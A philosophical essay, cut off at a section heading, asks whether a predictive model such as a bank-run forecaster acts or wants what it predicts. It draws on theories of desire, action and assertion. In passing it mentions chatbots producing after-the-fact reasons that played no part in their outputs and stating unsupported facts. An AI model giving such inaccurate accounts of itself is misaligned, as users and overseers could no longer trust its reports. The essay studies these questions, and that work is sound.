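# Do a predictive model's outputs count as actions, and could it want what it predicts?

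## What do action-based theories of desire ask of a model that only predicts?

A predictive model is a program that takes in information about a situation and returns probabilities for something not yet known, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or which word comes next in a sentence. A pure predictor returns only predictions. Whether a pure predictor could want anything depends on what wanting is. Many philosophers hold an action-based theory of desire, on which wanting an outcome is being disposed to act in ways that bring it about. Pure predictors are a hard case for this theory because it is far from obvious that they act at all.

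Suppose a banking supervisor uses a model to watch one bank. Each morning the model takes in the bank's deposit flows, its share price and current interest rates, and returns a single number, the probability that depositors will rush to withdraw their money within the week. If that probability rises from 0.04 on Monday to 0.7 on Thursday, could the model want the bank run to happen?

Most people would deny that the model wants what it predicts, and they may well be right, but explaining why is harder than it looks. If Thursday's forecast leaks, depositors may withdraw their money because of it, and the model's output will have helped cause the run it predicted. If a person did that on purpose, anyone would say she wanted the run. On an action-based theory, the model can't want anything if its outputs aren't actions, but if they are, there is a short argument that it wants what it predicts.

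### How a predictive model works

The bank model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The computer takes the day's figures, combines them with the parameters by multiplying and adding, and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

The parameters get their values in training. The developers collect records of past weeks at many banks, each with the bank's figures and a note of whether a run followed. The model returns a probability for each record, and the training program scores it with a scoring rule, a formula that compares a probability forecast with what happened. A common scoring rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a run followed, a forecast of 0.7 scores ln 0.7, about −0.36, and a forecast of 0.04 scores about −3.22. A perfect score is zero. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction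 that would have raised the score, and repeats this process many times.

This scoring rule favours honest numbers. Take all the past weeks with a certain set of figures, and let q be the fraction of them that ended in a run. A model that returns p for each of those weeks gets an average score of

q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which holds only where p = q. The best number to return is therefore the true frequency, and overstating or understating the risk doesn't improve on it. The runs in the training records also happened, or failed to happen, before the model returned anything, so its outputs in training can't make those runs more or less likely.

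A language model works the same way with more possible outcomes. The input is a stretch of text, and the output is a probability for every word or piece of a word in a large vocabulary. In training, the score depends on the word that actually came next in the text. Separate software, rather than the model, writes new text. It draws a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. After "The depositors queued outside the", the model might give "bank" 0.6 and "branch" 0.25. If the software draws "branch", a random number generator determined that result, and the model would have been the same if the draw had been "bank". Commercial chatbots are then trained further on human ratings and success at tasks, so pure prediction describes how they start out better than how they end up.

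A scaffold is a program built around a model to read its outputs and do something with them. The bank model's scaffold only displays the number on a screen.

### Three versions of the theory

Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get. Trying cannot be the whole of wanting, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) has the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango, has none in the house and is unwilling to go shopping. She is not trying to get a mango, but she would if it were less trouble. Defenders of the theory therefore speak of dispositions, which can be present without showing themselves, as sugar in a dry jar is still soluble. The result is the simple version:

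> Wanting p is being disposed to act so as to bring about p.

Here p stands for a state of affairs, such as a run on the bank. The formula sets no condition on what the agent believes its behaviour will lead to, so the simple version is easy to satisfy. Critics think it is far too easy, because a woman with a stutter would count as wanting to stutter.

The belief-guided version adds what is missing:

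> Wanting p is being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p.

Smith set out a theory of this kind in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and in later work. It fits Janet well. Going to the fridge, going to the shop and asking a friend belong together because she believes each might get her a mango. The theory is harder to apply to the bank model. To want a run in this sense, the model would need something like a belief about its own outputs, for instance that showing 0.7 on the supervisor's screen makes a run more likely than showing 0.04. Records of deposits and share prices need not contain any information about the model or the people who read its outputs.

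Stalnaker (1984) deliberately defines desire and belief in terms of each other. A person desires that P when she is disposed to behave in ways that "would tend to bring it about that P" if her beliefs were true. She believes that P when she is disposed to behave in ways that would tend to satisfy her desires if P and her other beliefs were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) explain in *AI Wellbeing* that someone who holds such a view has to check whether a system's dispositions, taken as a whole, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

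This works fairly well for a person, because a lifetime of behaviour fits far fewer combinations of belief and desire than one trip to the tap does. The bank model's only behaviour is a column of numbers. A belief that a run is 70 per cent likely and a desire to report the true odds would explain Thursday's entry, and the same kind of pairing would explain all the others. A desire for runs, combined with a belief that accurate numbers make depositors panic, would also explain every entry. The second explanation is silly, but the numbers don't rule it out. A critic who wants to rule it out will need other grounds, such as how the model was developed or what goes on inside it.

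Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the same test to systems with much richer scaffolds. Their main example is the set of characters in a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. A program around a language model keeps a file of each character's goals and observations, and uses the model to turn these into plans. One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that on a view like Stalnaker's such characters have beliefs and desires. They base this on behaviour that varies with circumstances but keeps working towards the party, and the bank model shows no such behaviour.

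The definitions don't require a brain, consciousness or any particular inner design, so the bank model can't be ruled out just because it is only arithmetic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple program trained by reward could count as having beliefs, if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goal. Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, relaxes the conditions further. He points out that perceptions and memories often guide behaviour as well as beliefs do, and his formula requires only that the relevant informational states be accurate. On his account, the relevant states are about where to find the thing wanted or how to obtain it. A probability inside a model might count as an informational state, but a probability that a run will happen is not information about how to cause one.

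The function version comes from Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987):

> A desire for p is a state whose job, fixed by selection or learning, is to produce behaviour that brings about p.

A failing heart still has the job of pumping blood. Similarly, a desire can have the job of getting its owner water even when it doesn't dispose her to act. For the bank model, the relevant history is training, which kept whichever parameters scored well on old records. That seems to give the model's inner states the job of matching frequencies. It is hard to see how causing bank runs could have become the job of any of these states, since no number the model produced in training could affect the runs on record.

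If a result about predictors rests on these formulas, its weight depends on how well supported the action-based theory is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as the most widely held, and Pineda-Oliva calls it the default position. In *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) agree that it is popular but call it the main "dogma" about desire, which philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed and seldom defended in detail.

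### The Weather Watchers

The best-known attack on the theory concerns beings that cannot act. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the surface of their planet and care a great deal about the local weather. They think and feel, but they are by nature incapable of behaviour and are not even disposed to behave. They cannot call up a mental image at will, and they know they have no influence on the weather. Strawson holds that they can still want it to be sunny. If he is right, wanting does not consist in any disposition to act.

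Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the story succeeds. Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, are more guarded. They rely on the principle that someone with a desire is disposed to do what she believes will satisfy it, but allow that the principle may not cover creatures incapable of action.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker give the fullest reply, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection. They do not hold the action-based theory themselves, but they think a disposition to act is one necessary part of desire. If Wendy, a Weather Watcher who longs for snow and dislikes rain, could picture things at will and believed that picturing snow would help bring it on, she would picture snow. If she had the same ability and believed the same about rain, she would not picture rain. Wendy can never be in either situation, but the difference in what she would do comes from something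 about her as she is now, so she has the disposition even though it is permanently blocked. Döring and Eker still deny that she desires snow, on the separate ground that nobody desires a thing while believing that nothing they do could contribute to it. They conclude that she wishes for snow rather than desires it.

The first half of that reply depends on which conditions may count as triggering a disposition. Strawson excludes turning the thing into an agent. *Whimsical Desires* (Milligan 2007) illustrates that without some such limit, a heap of the chemicals that make up an opera-goer would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, given only that it was first arranged into an opera-goer. Milligan adds a stricter limit, which excludes changes in the agent's beliefs about which acts would work. He argues that someone who would act only after acquiring such a belief has at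 most a disposition to become disposed to act. He notes that others regard this distinction as a quibble, and cites *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (Smith 1998). Pineda-Oliva also allows such changes in belief, and counts a person as wanting the temperature to drop provided she would try to lower it if she came to believe she could.

The strict limits make sense for the bank model. A model changed enough to understand depositors and have the means to cause runs would be a different model, so the claim that it would cause them is weak evidence about what the bank model wants. Looser conditions can work in Wendy's case because Döring and Eker stipulate what she cares about. We have no such stipulation for the bank model, and its dispositions were supposed to be the evidence of what it cares about.

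Strawson stipulates that the Weather Watchers have minds but no behaviour, so they bear on whether wanting requires the ability to act. The bank model is the opposite case, since it produces an output every morning but whether it wants anything is an open question. It bears on whether producing an output that brings about an outcome is enough for wanting that outcome. Döring and Eker classify Wendy's desire as only a wish because she is convinced that nothing she could do would help. A model with no representation of its own influence has no such conviction, so it passes their test, but only trivially, as a thermometer would.

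### What rests on the action-based view

Whether an output is an action does not matter directly on four other theories of desire. On a pleasure-based theory, wanting p is being disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Strawson himself ties wanting to pleasure, and on that view the question is whether the model can feel anything. Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie hold that to want p is for p to appear good to one. T. M. Scanlon links desiring p to having one's attention keep returning to considerations that seem to count in favour of p. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, a creature wants p if it uses representations of p to drive reward-based learning, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a creature could have desires without being able to move or feel. Whether an output is an action does matter if some version of the action-based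 theory is true, and everything that follows is conditional on that.

### The argument

Granted the action-based theory, the case for saying that a pure predictor wants what it predicts has three premises:

1. Issuing an output is an action.
2. The output tends to bring about p.
3. It does so through the right kind of disposition.

Therefore the model wants p.

The first premise depends partly on how broad a notion of action the theory uses. Milligan reports that Strawson means overt public behaviour. Döring and Eker include speech acts and mental acts, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count verbal behaviour. A number on a screen is public, but so are many events that aren't actions, such as a sneeze, and theories of action differ over what distinguishes actions from other public events. On the broadest notion, the model might act by computing the number, before any scaffold displays it.

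The second premise concerns what an output causes, which is easy to confuse with what it is about. Thursday's 0.7 is about a run whatever happens next. It causes nothing if it stays in a log file, but it may prevent the run if it prompts the central bank to lend the bank money. By the same reasoning, the model would then be a candidate for wanting there to be no run. The premise can therefore be true of one model and false of an identical model whose output is used differently.

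The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which requires something different under each version of the theory. Under the simple version, a steady tendency to act in ways that lead to p is enough, so the premise adds little to the other two. The function version requires a state whose function is to bring p about. For the belief-guided version, Döring and Eker's comparison with Wendy suggests a test. Suppose the model had reliable information in one case that high numbers set off runs, and in another that low numbers do, perhaps because depositors have learned to read official calm as a bad sign. If the model wanted a run, its outputs would be high in the first case and low in the second. If they followed the same pattern in both, the run would be a side effect of the numbers, however often it happened.

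Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the right disposition is sufficient for wanting. It is sufficient on the action-based theory, which identifies the desire with the disposition. Döring and Eker claim only that the disposition is necessary, and Grant and Phillips-Brown's principle also implies only that. If we accept no more than this, the failure of a premise can show that the model does not want the run, but the truth of all three cannot show that it does.

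## Is producing an output something the model does?

The premise that issuing an output is an action is hard to assess until we know which event it refers to. On Thursday morning the computer calculates 0.7 from the bank's figures, and the scaffold shows that number on the supervisor's screen. With a language model, a word is also drawn from a list of probabilities. The action might be doing the computation, producing the list, drawing the word or displaying the result.

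Displaying the output is something the scaffold does, since the model returns the same number with the screen unplugged. The random draw is also a poor candidate for something the model does, as a guessing game in Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows. A user tells a chatbot to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". A few questions later, the user asks for the number and gets 7. Suppose the software always takes the highest-scoring word until the last question, and draws at random only for the final answer. The model is then in the same state in every run up to that answer, yet one run may end in 7 and another in 3. The random draw determines which number comes out, so nothing in the model can have settled on 7 beforehand. If the software instead takes the highest-scoring word every time, it applies a fixed rule to the scores, and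 Shkolnikov holds that this adds no act of choice inside the model.

That leaves the computation and the probabilities it produces. Shkolnikov treats the order of the scores as the evidence of what a model prefers, but in a pure predictor a high score only means that a word is likely. After "The patient had no pulse and", the word "died" may get a high score, but this doesn't show that the model prefers the patient to die.

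In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations mainly in the language model, and for dispositions to act mainly in the chatbot, which developers build by adding sampling software to the model. The chatbot might therefore act even if the model inside it does not.

### Intentions and reasons

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces the problem of action with Wittgenstein's question about what is left when we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. If a sleeping person's arm goes up because someone tickles them, they have not raised it.

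Donald Davidson held that a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under some description, and that an intentional act has a belief and a desire among its causes. A woman who deliberately spills her coffee, thinking it is tea, has acted because she meant to spill whatever was in the cup, but she has not acted if someone jogged her elbow and made her spill it. The consequences of an intentional act also count as things the person did. If a man intentionally flicks a switch and this alerts a burglar, then alerting the burglar is something he did, even if he didn't know anyone was there.

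By Davidson's test, setting off the run was something the model did if it returned 0.7 intentionally under any description, even "reporting the odds". That would not show that the model wanted the run, just as the man who alerted the burglar did not want to. If there is no such description, the run is just an effect of the number, as a broken window is an effect of a swinging bat. The developers use the number to report the odds, but nothing about the arithmetic suggests that the model has that purpose too.

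Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question doesn't apply if the person didn't know she was doing the thing, or if a sudden noise made her jump. Suppose we ask why the model returned 0.7 on Thursday when it had returned 0.04 on Monday. The answer is that deposits and the share price fell sharply. Those are reasons for believing that a run is coming, which are different from reasons for producing the output.

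Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957) with much the same contrast, between "I am going to be sick," which is normally a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk," which normally expresses an intention. A speaker who is asked why would explain the first by describing symptoms and the second by saying what the walk is for. A human forecaster can give both kinds of answer, because she has evidence for her forecast and a reason for issuing it, such as a boss who needs it by nine. For the bank model, any answer of the second kind is about the developers or the supervisor. A chatbot will reply if a user types "Why?", but the question becomes part of its input, and Shkolnikov warns that the model may produce a reason that had no part in producing its earlier words.

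### Guidance and learning

Davidson and Anscombe start from adults who have reasons, but simpler things may also act. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* presents Harry Frankfurt's account, which starts from simpler cases, as an alternative to theories that identify actions by their causes. Frankfurt looks at whether the agent guides the movement while it is happening. A driver coasting downhill may touch nothing and still be guiding the car, because she would steer if it drifted. A spider guides its legs as it walks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places this activity above involuntary behaviour and below intentional action. By contrast, a person's pupils widen when the light fades, and this serves a purpose, but a mechanism in her controls it and she does not.

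A thermostat comes closer to guidance than the bank model does, because it turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. But it still resembles the pupil more than the spider. *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity* is about how movements caused by inner states can count as movements of the whole agent, and it is hard to say what the whole agent would be in a thermostat. The bank model doesn't correct itself at all, since its computation runs once from the figures to the number, with no step that could detect and correct an error. A language model writing a paragraph can do a little better, because each new word goes back into the input and a later sentence can correct an earlier one. A pure predictor makes the correction where a human writer probably would have made it.

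Fred Dretske took behaviour to be a process in which an inner state causes an outward change. In this sense, the bank model's behaviour is the whole process by which its inner state produces the 0.7. Dretske counted behaviour as action only if thought governs it, and *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) explains what he meant. An inner state must correlate with a feature of the environment, and the system must learn, partly because of that correlation, to produce a certain output when it is in that state. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these conditions. A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but it does not meet them, because the manufacturer set up that connection and the thermostat did not learn it.

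The bank model meets Dretske's conditions. Training strengthened the link between some inner pattern and high numbers because that pattern went with heavy withdrawals. Butlin objects to Dretske that AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also meets the conditions, though it pursues no goal and nobody would naturally call it an agent. Dretske's account seems even odder when applied to weather forecasting. Traditional weather models solve equations written by physicists, while some newer ones learn from decades of records. If one of each kind issued identical forecasts, only the learned model's forecasts could be actions on Dretske's account.

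Butlin's remedy is to require learning that is sensitive to what outputs lead to. He has in mind reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards and its outputs affect what it encounters next. One such program learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen, with the game score as its reward. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each move, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

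R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the reward the program has just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number, usually a little below one, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a move earns nothing immediately but leads to a position worth 10. With γ at 0.9 and a current estimate of 2 for the move, the formula gives 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate goes up and the program becomes more likely to choose the move because of the position it leads to.

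AlexNet could not learn to choose outputs for their effect on later inputs, because in training it received the correct answer for each picture and its outputs had no effect on which picture came next. Butlin draws the same conclusion about language models that have learned only to predict the next word. When people use these models to write long texts, each word does affect the next input, but the training gave the models no way to learn to choose a word for the sake of later ones.

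| Device | Does its output change what it takes in next? | Did it learn its responses? | Did it learn them for their later effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No |
| Weather model trained on records | No | Yes | No |
| Language model trained only on next words | Only when it writes | Yes | No |
| Atari player | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On Butlin's criterion, only the Atari player acts. Suppose developers train a program to copy the Atari player's moves by showing it the correct move for every situation. The copy might play identically, but Butlin accepts that it is not an agent, because its own learning was never sensitive to what the moves led to. This fits badly with the simple version of the action-based theory, which concerns only what a thing is now disposed to do, but fits well with the function version, on which history also matters.

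Butlin's reason for denying agency to next-word predictors doesn't apply to most commercial chatbots, because developers train them further with reinforcement learning. Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead through a model of their environment may even act for reasons.

### The circularity problem

Davidson's account makes it difficult to apply the action-based theory to a model. On that theory, we show that the model wants something by finding a disposition to act, but on Davidson's account its outputs are acts only if a desire helped cause them. So we would have to find a desire before anything could count as evidence of one.

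The model might return its numbers out of a desire to report the odds, and the pattern of those acts might reveal a separate desire for bank runs. But on the action-based theory, the desire to report the odds is itself a disposition to act, so whether the model has it depends on whether returning the numbers counts as acting. This rarely causes trouble with people, because nobody seriously doubts that they act, but the bank model has no undisputed actions to start from.

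One way out is to ascribe action, belief and desire all at once. None of them has to come first, because we judge the explanation of the system's behaviour as a whole. Stalnaker's paired definitions already treat belief and desire this way, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe the two as a "package deal" for interpretationists. Interpretationists think that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires explain it best. Davidson was a prominent interpretationist, so this reply was available to him.

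The reply works, but it helps little with the bank model. If we know that a chess program is trying to win, we can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing anything about its code. Saying that a pocket calculator wants to give correct answers adds nothing to what we can already predict from arithmetic, and the same is true of the bank model. We predict its number for Thursday by estimating how often weeks like this one ended in a run, and assuming that the model wants to tell the truth doesn't change that estimate.

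The other way to avoid the circle is to weaken "action" to "behaviour", meaning any output that an inner state causes, so that no desire has to be among the causes. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman also take a broad view of action. In *Agents and Their Actions*, they argue against Davidson that some human actions are not intentional under any description, and that there are inanimate agents. If acid acts when it dissolves zinc, there is no obvious reason to deny that the bank model acts when it returns a number.

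With "behaviour" in place of "action", the simple version implies that a barometer wants boats to stay in harbour. When air pressure falls, a sealed metal capsule inside the barometer expands and moves the needle towards "Storm", and skippers who see this stay in harbour. The barometer is therefore steadily disposed to behave in a way that keeps boats in harbour, but nobody should accept that it wants this. The belief-guided version excludes the barometer because it has no beliefs, but to decide which devices do have beliefs, we would probably have to go back to ascribing beliefs, desires and actions together. The function version may not exclude the barometer either, because makers may have kept the designs that kept sailors alive, which could make keeping boats in harbour part of its function.

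Butlin's criterion avoids both problems. It doesn't require actions to have a desire among their causes, and it excludes the barometer because a barometer doesn't learn. Anyone who adopts it to avoid the circularity must also accept that a pure predictor's outputs are not actions.

A defender of machine minds might object to requiring a special kind of cause. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, argues that belief and desire are "shallow" concepts, which depend less on a system's machinery than other mental concepts do. He thinks it too quick to dismiss a language model's mind because the model is "just" predicting the next word, since describing its mechanism need not rule out describing it in terms of beliefs and goals. He suggests that it may be right to attribute beliefs and desires to language models in a limited way, on a scale with several dimensions that still separates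 them from people and from simpler devices. This defence is reasonable for a system whose behaviour is rich enough to need such a description, but the bank model's behaviour is too simple to need one.

### Is text enough to act with?

A language model's output is far more varied than a column of numbers, but a critic may still say that producing text is too limited for the model's behaviour to consist of actions. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that much human action now takes place in text. They imagine a person who acts only through text. She could order groceries, run a company or end a friendship, and they see no reason why she couldn't have beliefs and desires.

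The obvious objection is that the woman in the example chooses her words to achieve a goal. She types "two loaves, please" because she is hungry and believes the message will get her bread. The example assumes from the start that she is acting, so it can show only that someone who already has goals can act by producing text, and the dispute is about whether a language model has goals.

Even she doesn't need varied outputs to act. If she could send only one number a day between 0 and 1, she could still send 0.9 to frighten depositors or 0.1 to calm them. By this standard, the bank model's single number could also be a means of acting, but we have no reason to think the model uses it that way. This objection doesn't refute Goldstein and Levinstein, who need the example only to answer the complaint that text is too narrow. But their argument can't establish the premise that issuing an output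 is an action.

Variety matters more as evidence, because varied behaviour gives an interpreter more to explain. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments in which Mei and colleagues (2024) had chatbots play the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. ChatGPT-3 tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. ChatGPT-4's offers did not change, but it asked for a smaller share as responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein consider behaviour in such games suggestive but not decisive evidence of planning. But people who have just played the responder may well make more generous offers, and a good predictor of human text would reproduce that change without planning. The experiments also used chatbots, so the results provide little evidence about pure predictors.

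Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change the output, which makes it hard to see the outputs as means to one goal. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. If so, the text so far determines the goal. The same pure predictor could continue the moves of a player who wants to win or of one who is losing on purpose, so it would be arbitrary to attribute either desire to the predictor itself.

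### Agency by degrees

Whether an output is an action may not have a yes-or-no answer. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) treat agency as a matter of degree. They work at LawZero, an AI safety organisation trying to build a system with great understanding and no goals of its own. They measure agency along three dimensions. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, a chess robot can move pieces, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that fits those preferences. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. They count a system as an agent to the extent that it scores high on all three.

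The bank model has hardly any affordances, and its intelligence is narrow. Its goal-directedness matters most to the question of desire. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that a classifier trained with the logarithmic score has no goal-directedness, because training only fits it to the observations. But they think it does have a preference if its developers artificially give one class double weight.

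Applied to the bank model, double weight on runs would mean training it to maximise

2q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

where q is again the true frequency of runs and p is the number the model returns. The best p is now 2q/(1 + q). If one week in ten ends in a run, the model returns about 0.18 where it would previously have returned 0.10.

The extra weight makes the model lean towards predicting runs, but this probably isn't a preference for runs. A supervisor who dreads runs might ask for this weighting because she would rather have false alarms than miss one. The model overstates the risk every week, whether that makes a run more or less likely, so it fails the test that Wendy's case suggested. The extra weight reflects the supervisor's preference about errors.

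Fornasiere and colleagues apply the same distinction to language models. They think a model that has learned only the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but that developers can easily make it goal-directed with a scaffold or further training. Sampling text from it can also produce agent-like behaviour, because the model imitates text written by people, who are agents. They hope to keep goals out of their own system through consequence invariance, which restricts what its training can respond to.

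Treating agency as a matter of degree is useful for limiting risk, because a designer can reduce one dimension of agency while increasing another. But it doesn't help show that a pure predictor wants what it predicts. If agency includes having preferences, we have to establish that the predictor has them before we can call its outputs actions, so using those outputs as evidence of preferences is circular. If agency includes only affordances, even a scale acts to some small degree when it displays a weight, so acting in this sense isn't evidence of wanting anything.

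### Could the computation be a mental action?

The computation itself might still count as an action. Strawson was thinking only of public behaviour, but a theory of desire that also includes mental acts, such as Milligan's example of mental arithmetic, can allow that a creature acts while sitting still. Davidson was also willing to extend the idea of bodily movement to deciding and computing, though he called these examples difficult.

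Much of what happens in a person's mind is not something the person does. A woman who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head decides to start, keeps track of where she is, and can check a step or give up. When she sees an old friend and a name comes to her, she does none of these things, although her brain is active. The bank model works with numbers, as she does when she multiplies, but its computation is more like the way the name comes to her, because it starts when the scaffold supplies the figures and goes through the same fixed sequence of operations every time.

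Some translation programs draft several sentences and compare their probabilities before returning one. Butlin argues that this isn't agency, because the program doesn't choose the sentence for its effect on later inputs. He says the same would be true of a language model that learned to look ahead internally at possible later words, if it did so only to predict the next word better. Someone with a broader notion of mental action could disagree, because comparing drafts and rejecting some seems to be part of how people think.

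Even if computing is a mental action in the broader sense, it is the wrong action to support the argument. Computing 0.7 produces an answer but does nothing by itself to bring about a run, so the desire it most directly supports is a desire to have the answer.

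## Is a forecast an assertion, and what would its speaker want?

The supervisor reads the 0.7 on her screen as a statement about the bank. People usually make statements on purpose. If the model is stating something, its output may be an action after all, and we can ask what someone who makes a statement wants.

### What a forecaster commits herself to

The philosopher J. L. Austin studied what people do by speaking, now called speech acts. One of his examples was "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow", which makes a bet rather than merely describing one. He also distinguished three acts within a single utterance. Suppose a cashier tells a customer, "The bank will run out of cash by Friday." Her locutionary act is uttering a sentence with that meaning. Her illocutionary act is what she does in saying it, such as predicting or warning. Her perlocutionary act is what she brings about by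 saying it, such as frightening the customer into emptying his account. If a forecast sets off a bank run, the run is a perlocutionary effect, and speakers often cause such effects without intending to.

John Searle later classed assertions, predictions and guesses as assertives, one of his families of illocutionary acts. *Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2014) describes assertives as acts in which the speaker commits herself to some degree to the truth of a claim and her words have to fit the world.

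Anscombe's shopping example explains this second feature, which philosophers call direction of fit. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if the wife's list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective wrote down "butter", the mistake is in his list, and he should correct it. Beliefs and assertions are like the detective's list, because they are mistaken when they don't match the world, while desires and orders are like the wife's.

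Searle thought that predictions differ from other assertives because they are about the future. Benton and Turri disagree, pointing out that cosmologists predict that the early universe was hot, and that a fan who missed last night's game can predict who won it. They propose that a person may predict something if and only if she properly expects it, meaning that her evidence makes it more likely than not and her confidence follows the evidence. A guess needs no evidence, while an assertion requires knowledge and a guarantee requires knowing that one knows. Speakers who commit to more earn more credit for being right.

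Cariani notes in *On Predicting* that "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" sounds fine, but "She will win but I don't know that she will" sounds wrong. He concludes that saying "I predict" that something will happen doesn't assert that it will, but that a plain "It will rain" is usually both a prediction and an assertion. Similarly, someone with a ticket in a fair lottery may predict that it will lose, but she shouldn't assert this if the odds are her only evidence.

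Cariani adds two conditions to Benton and Turri's. The evidence the speaker and her audience share must leave the question open, and there must be a serious possibility that evidence will turn up to settle it. He also relaxes their condition about likelihood, so a fan may predict that Spain will win the World Cup if Spain is more likely to win than any other team, even if its chance is below one half. Fuentes compares predictions with bets in *Predictive Illocutions and Conversational Scores*. In his view, a prediction puts on record that the speaker made it but doesn't add its content to what everyone in the conversation accepts.

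By these standards, Thursday's 0.7 would entitle someone to predict a run, and Monday's 0.04 would entitle her to predict that there won't be one. Neither would entitle her to assert what she predicts, because the model relies only on statistics, as the ticket holder does. The number itself is not obviously a prediction of either outcome. If it is a claim at all, it is a claim about the odds. Cariani's rough test for a prediction is whether a narrator could add, "That prediction turned out to be wrong." If a quiet week follows Thursday's 0.7, it would be unfair for the narrator to add this, since three in ten such weeks should be quiet.

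The word "predict" doesn't settle whether the model performs a speech act. Cariani distinguishes acts of predicting, which have an agent, from the predictions of a theory, which are propositions that follow from it. Special relativity predicts that a clock on a fast rocket will seem to run slow to someone on Earth, but the theory performs no act. The bank model's 0.7 follows from its formula and Thursday's figures in much the same way.

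### Can a model assert anything?

*The Polite Liar* (2025) assumes that language models assert things. If a chatbot without calendar access produces "The meeting is at 3 PM", the paper counts this as both an assertion that claims knowledge and a perlocutionary act of getting the user to rely on it.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend a similar position. They think existing theories of assertion are modelled too closely on human beings and that a more abstract theory would apply to machines, according to Williams and Bayne's *Chatting with Bots* (2024). Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever have neither developed such a theory nor shown that it would be better. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a later argument by Cappelen and Dever that language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. If that argument works, it most directly supports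 attributing desires to answer and to suggest.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current language models don't assert. They say an asserter must produce outputs with a descriptive function, which roughly means outputs that are supposed to be true or informative. A language model trained only to predict the next word fails this requirement, because its outputs are only supposed to be likely text. The bank model probably comes closer to meeting it, because its training favoured numbers that matched what happened to real banks.

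Butlin and Viebahn also require that others can sanction an asserter for getting things wrong. Williams and Bayne explain that this involves listeners tracking the speaker's credibility, the speaker being sensitive to this, and a loss of credibility being bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that users press whenever a reading is wrong. After enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself, but nobody would say that it makes assertions, because a bad reputation does it no harm. Likewise, the supervisor can record the bank model's errors and the developers can retrain it, but only people are worse off if nobody trusts it.

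Butlin and Viebahn think that losing credibility could probably be bad for a system only if it were conscious or cared about something. Using assertion to show that a model wants something therefore brings back the circularity problem.

Williams and Bayne think that chatbots come close to asserting. They compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. The toddler is a proto-asserter, meaning that she has some of the abilities assertion requires and others only in part. Chatbots often defend their claims or take them back, and they switch between stating, asking and pretending. They may also have states that resemble beliefs. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found patterns of internal activity in two language models that tracked whether a statement was true. Changing these patterns made the models treat false statements as true.

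The evidence about intentions bears more directly on wanting. Williams and Bayne cite Todd and colleagues (2023), who found internal states that represent a task, such as naming a country's capital or giving the opposite of a word, and could start or stop the task by altering the state. Williams and Bayne suggest that these states may work a little like intentions, with the same direction of fit as the wife's shopping list. But such a state produces an answer of a certain kind. If a model had a similar state for forecasting famines, the state would aim at producing a forecast.

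Williams and Bayne deny that the recalibrating thermometer is a proto-asserter, because it can't defend its readings, switch between ways of using language or understand its outputs. The bank model can't do these things either, so it isn't a proto-asserter on this view.

### Speaking for someone else, or for no one

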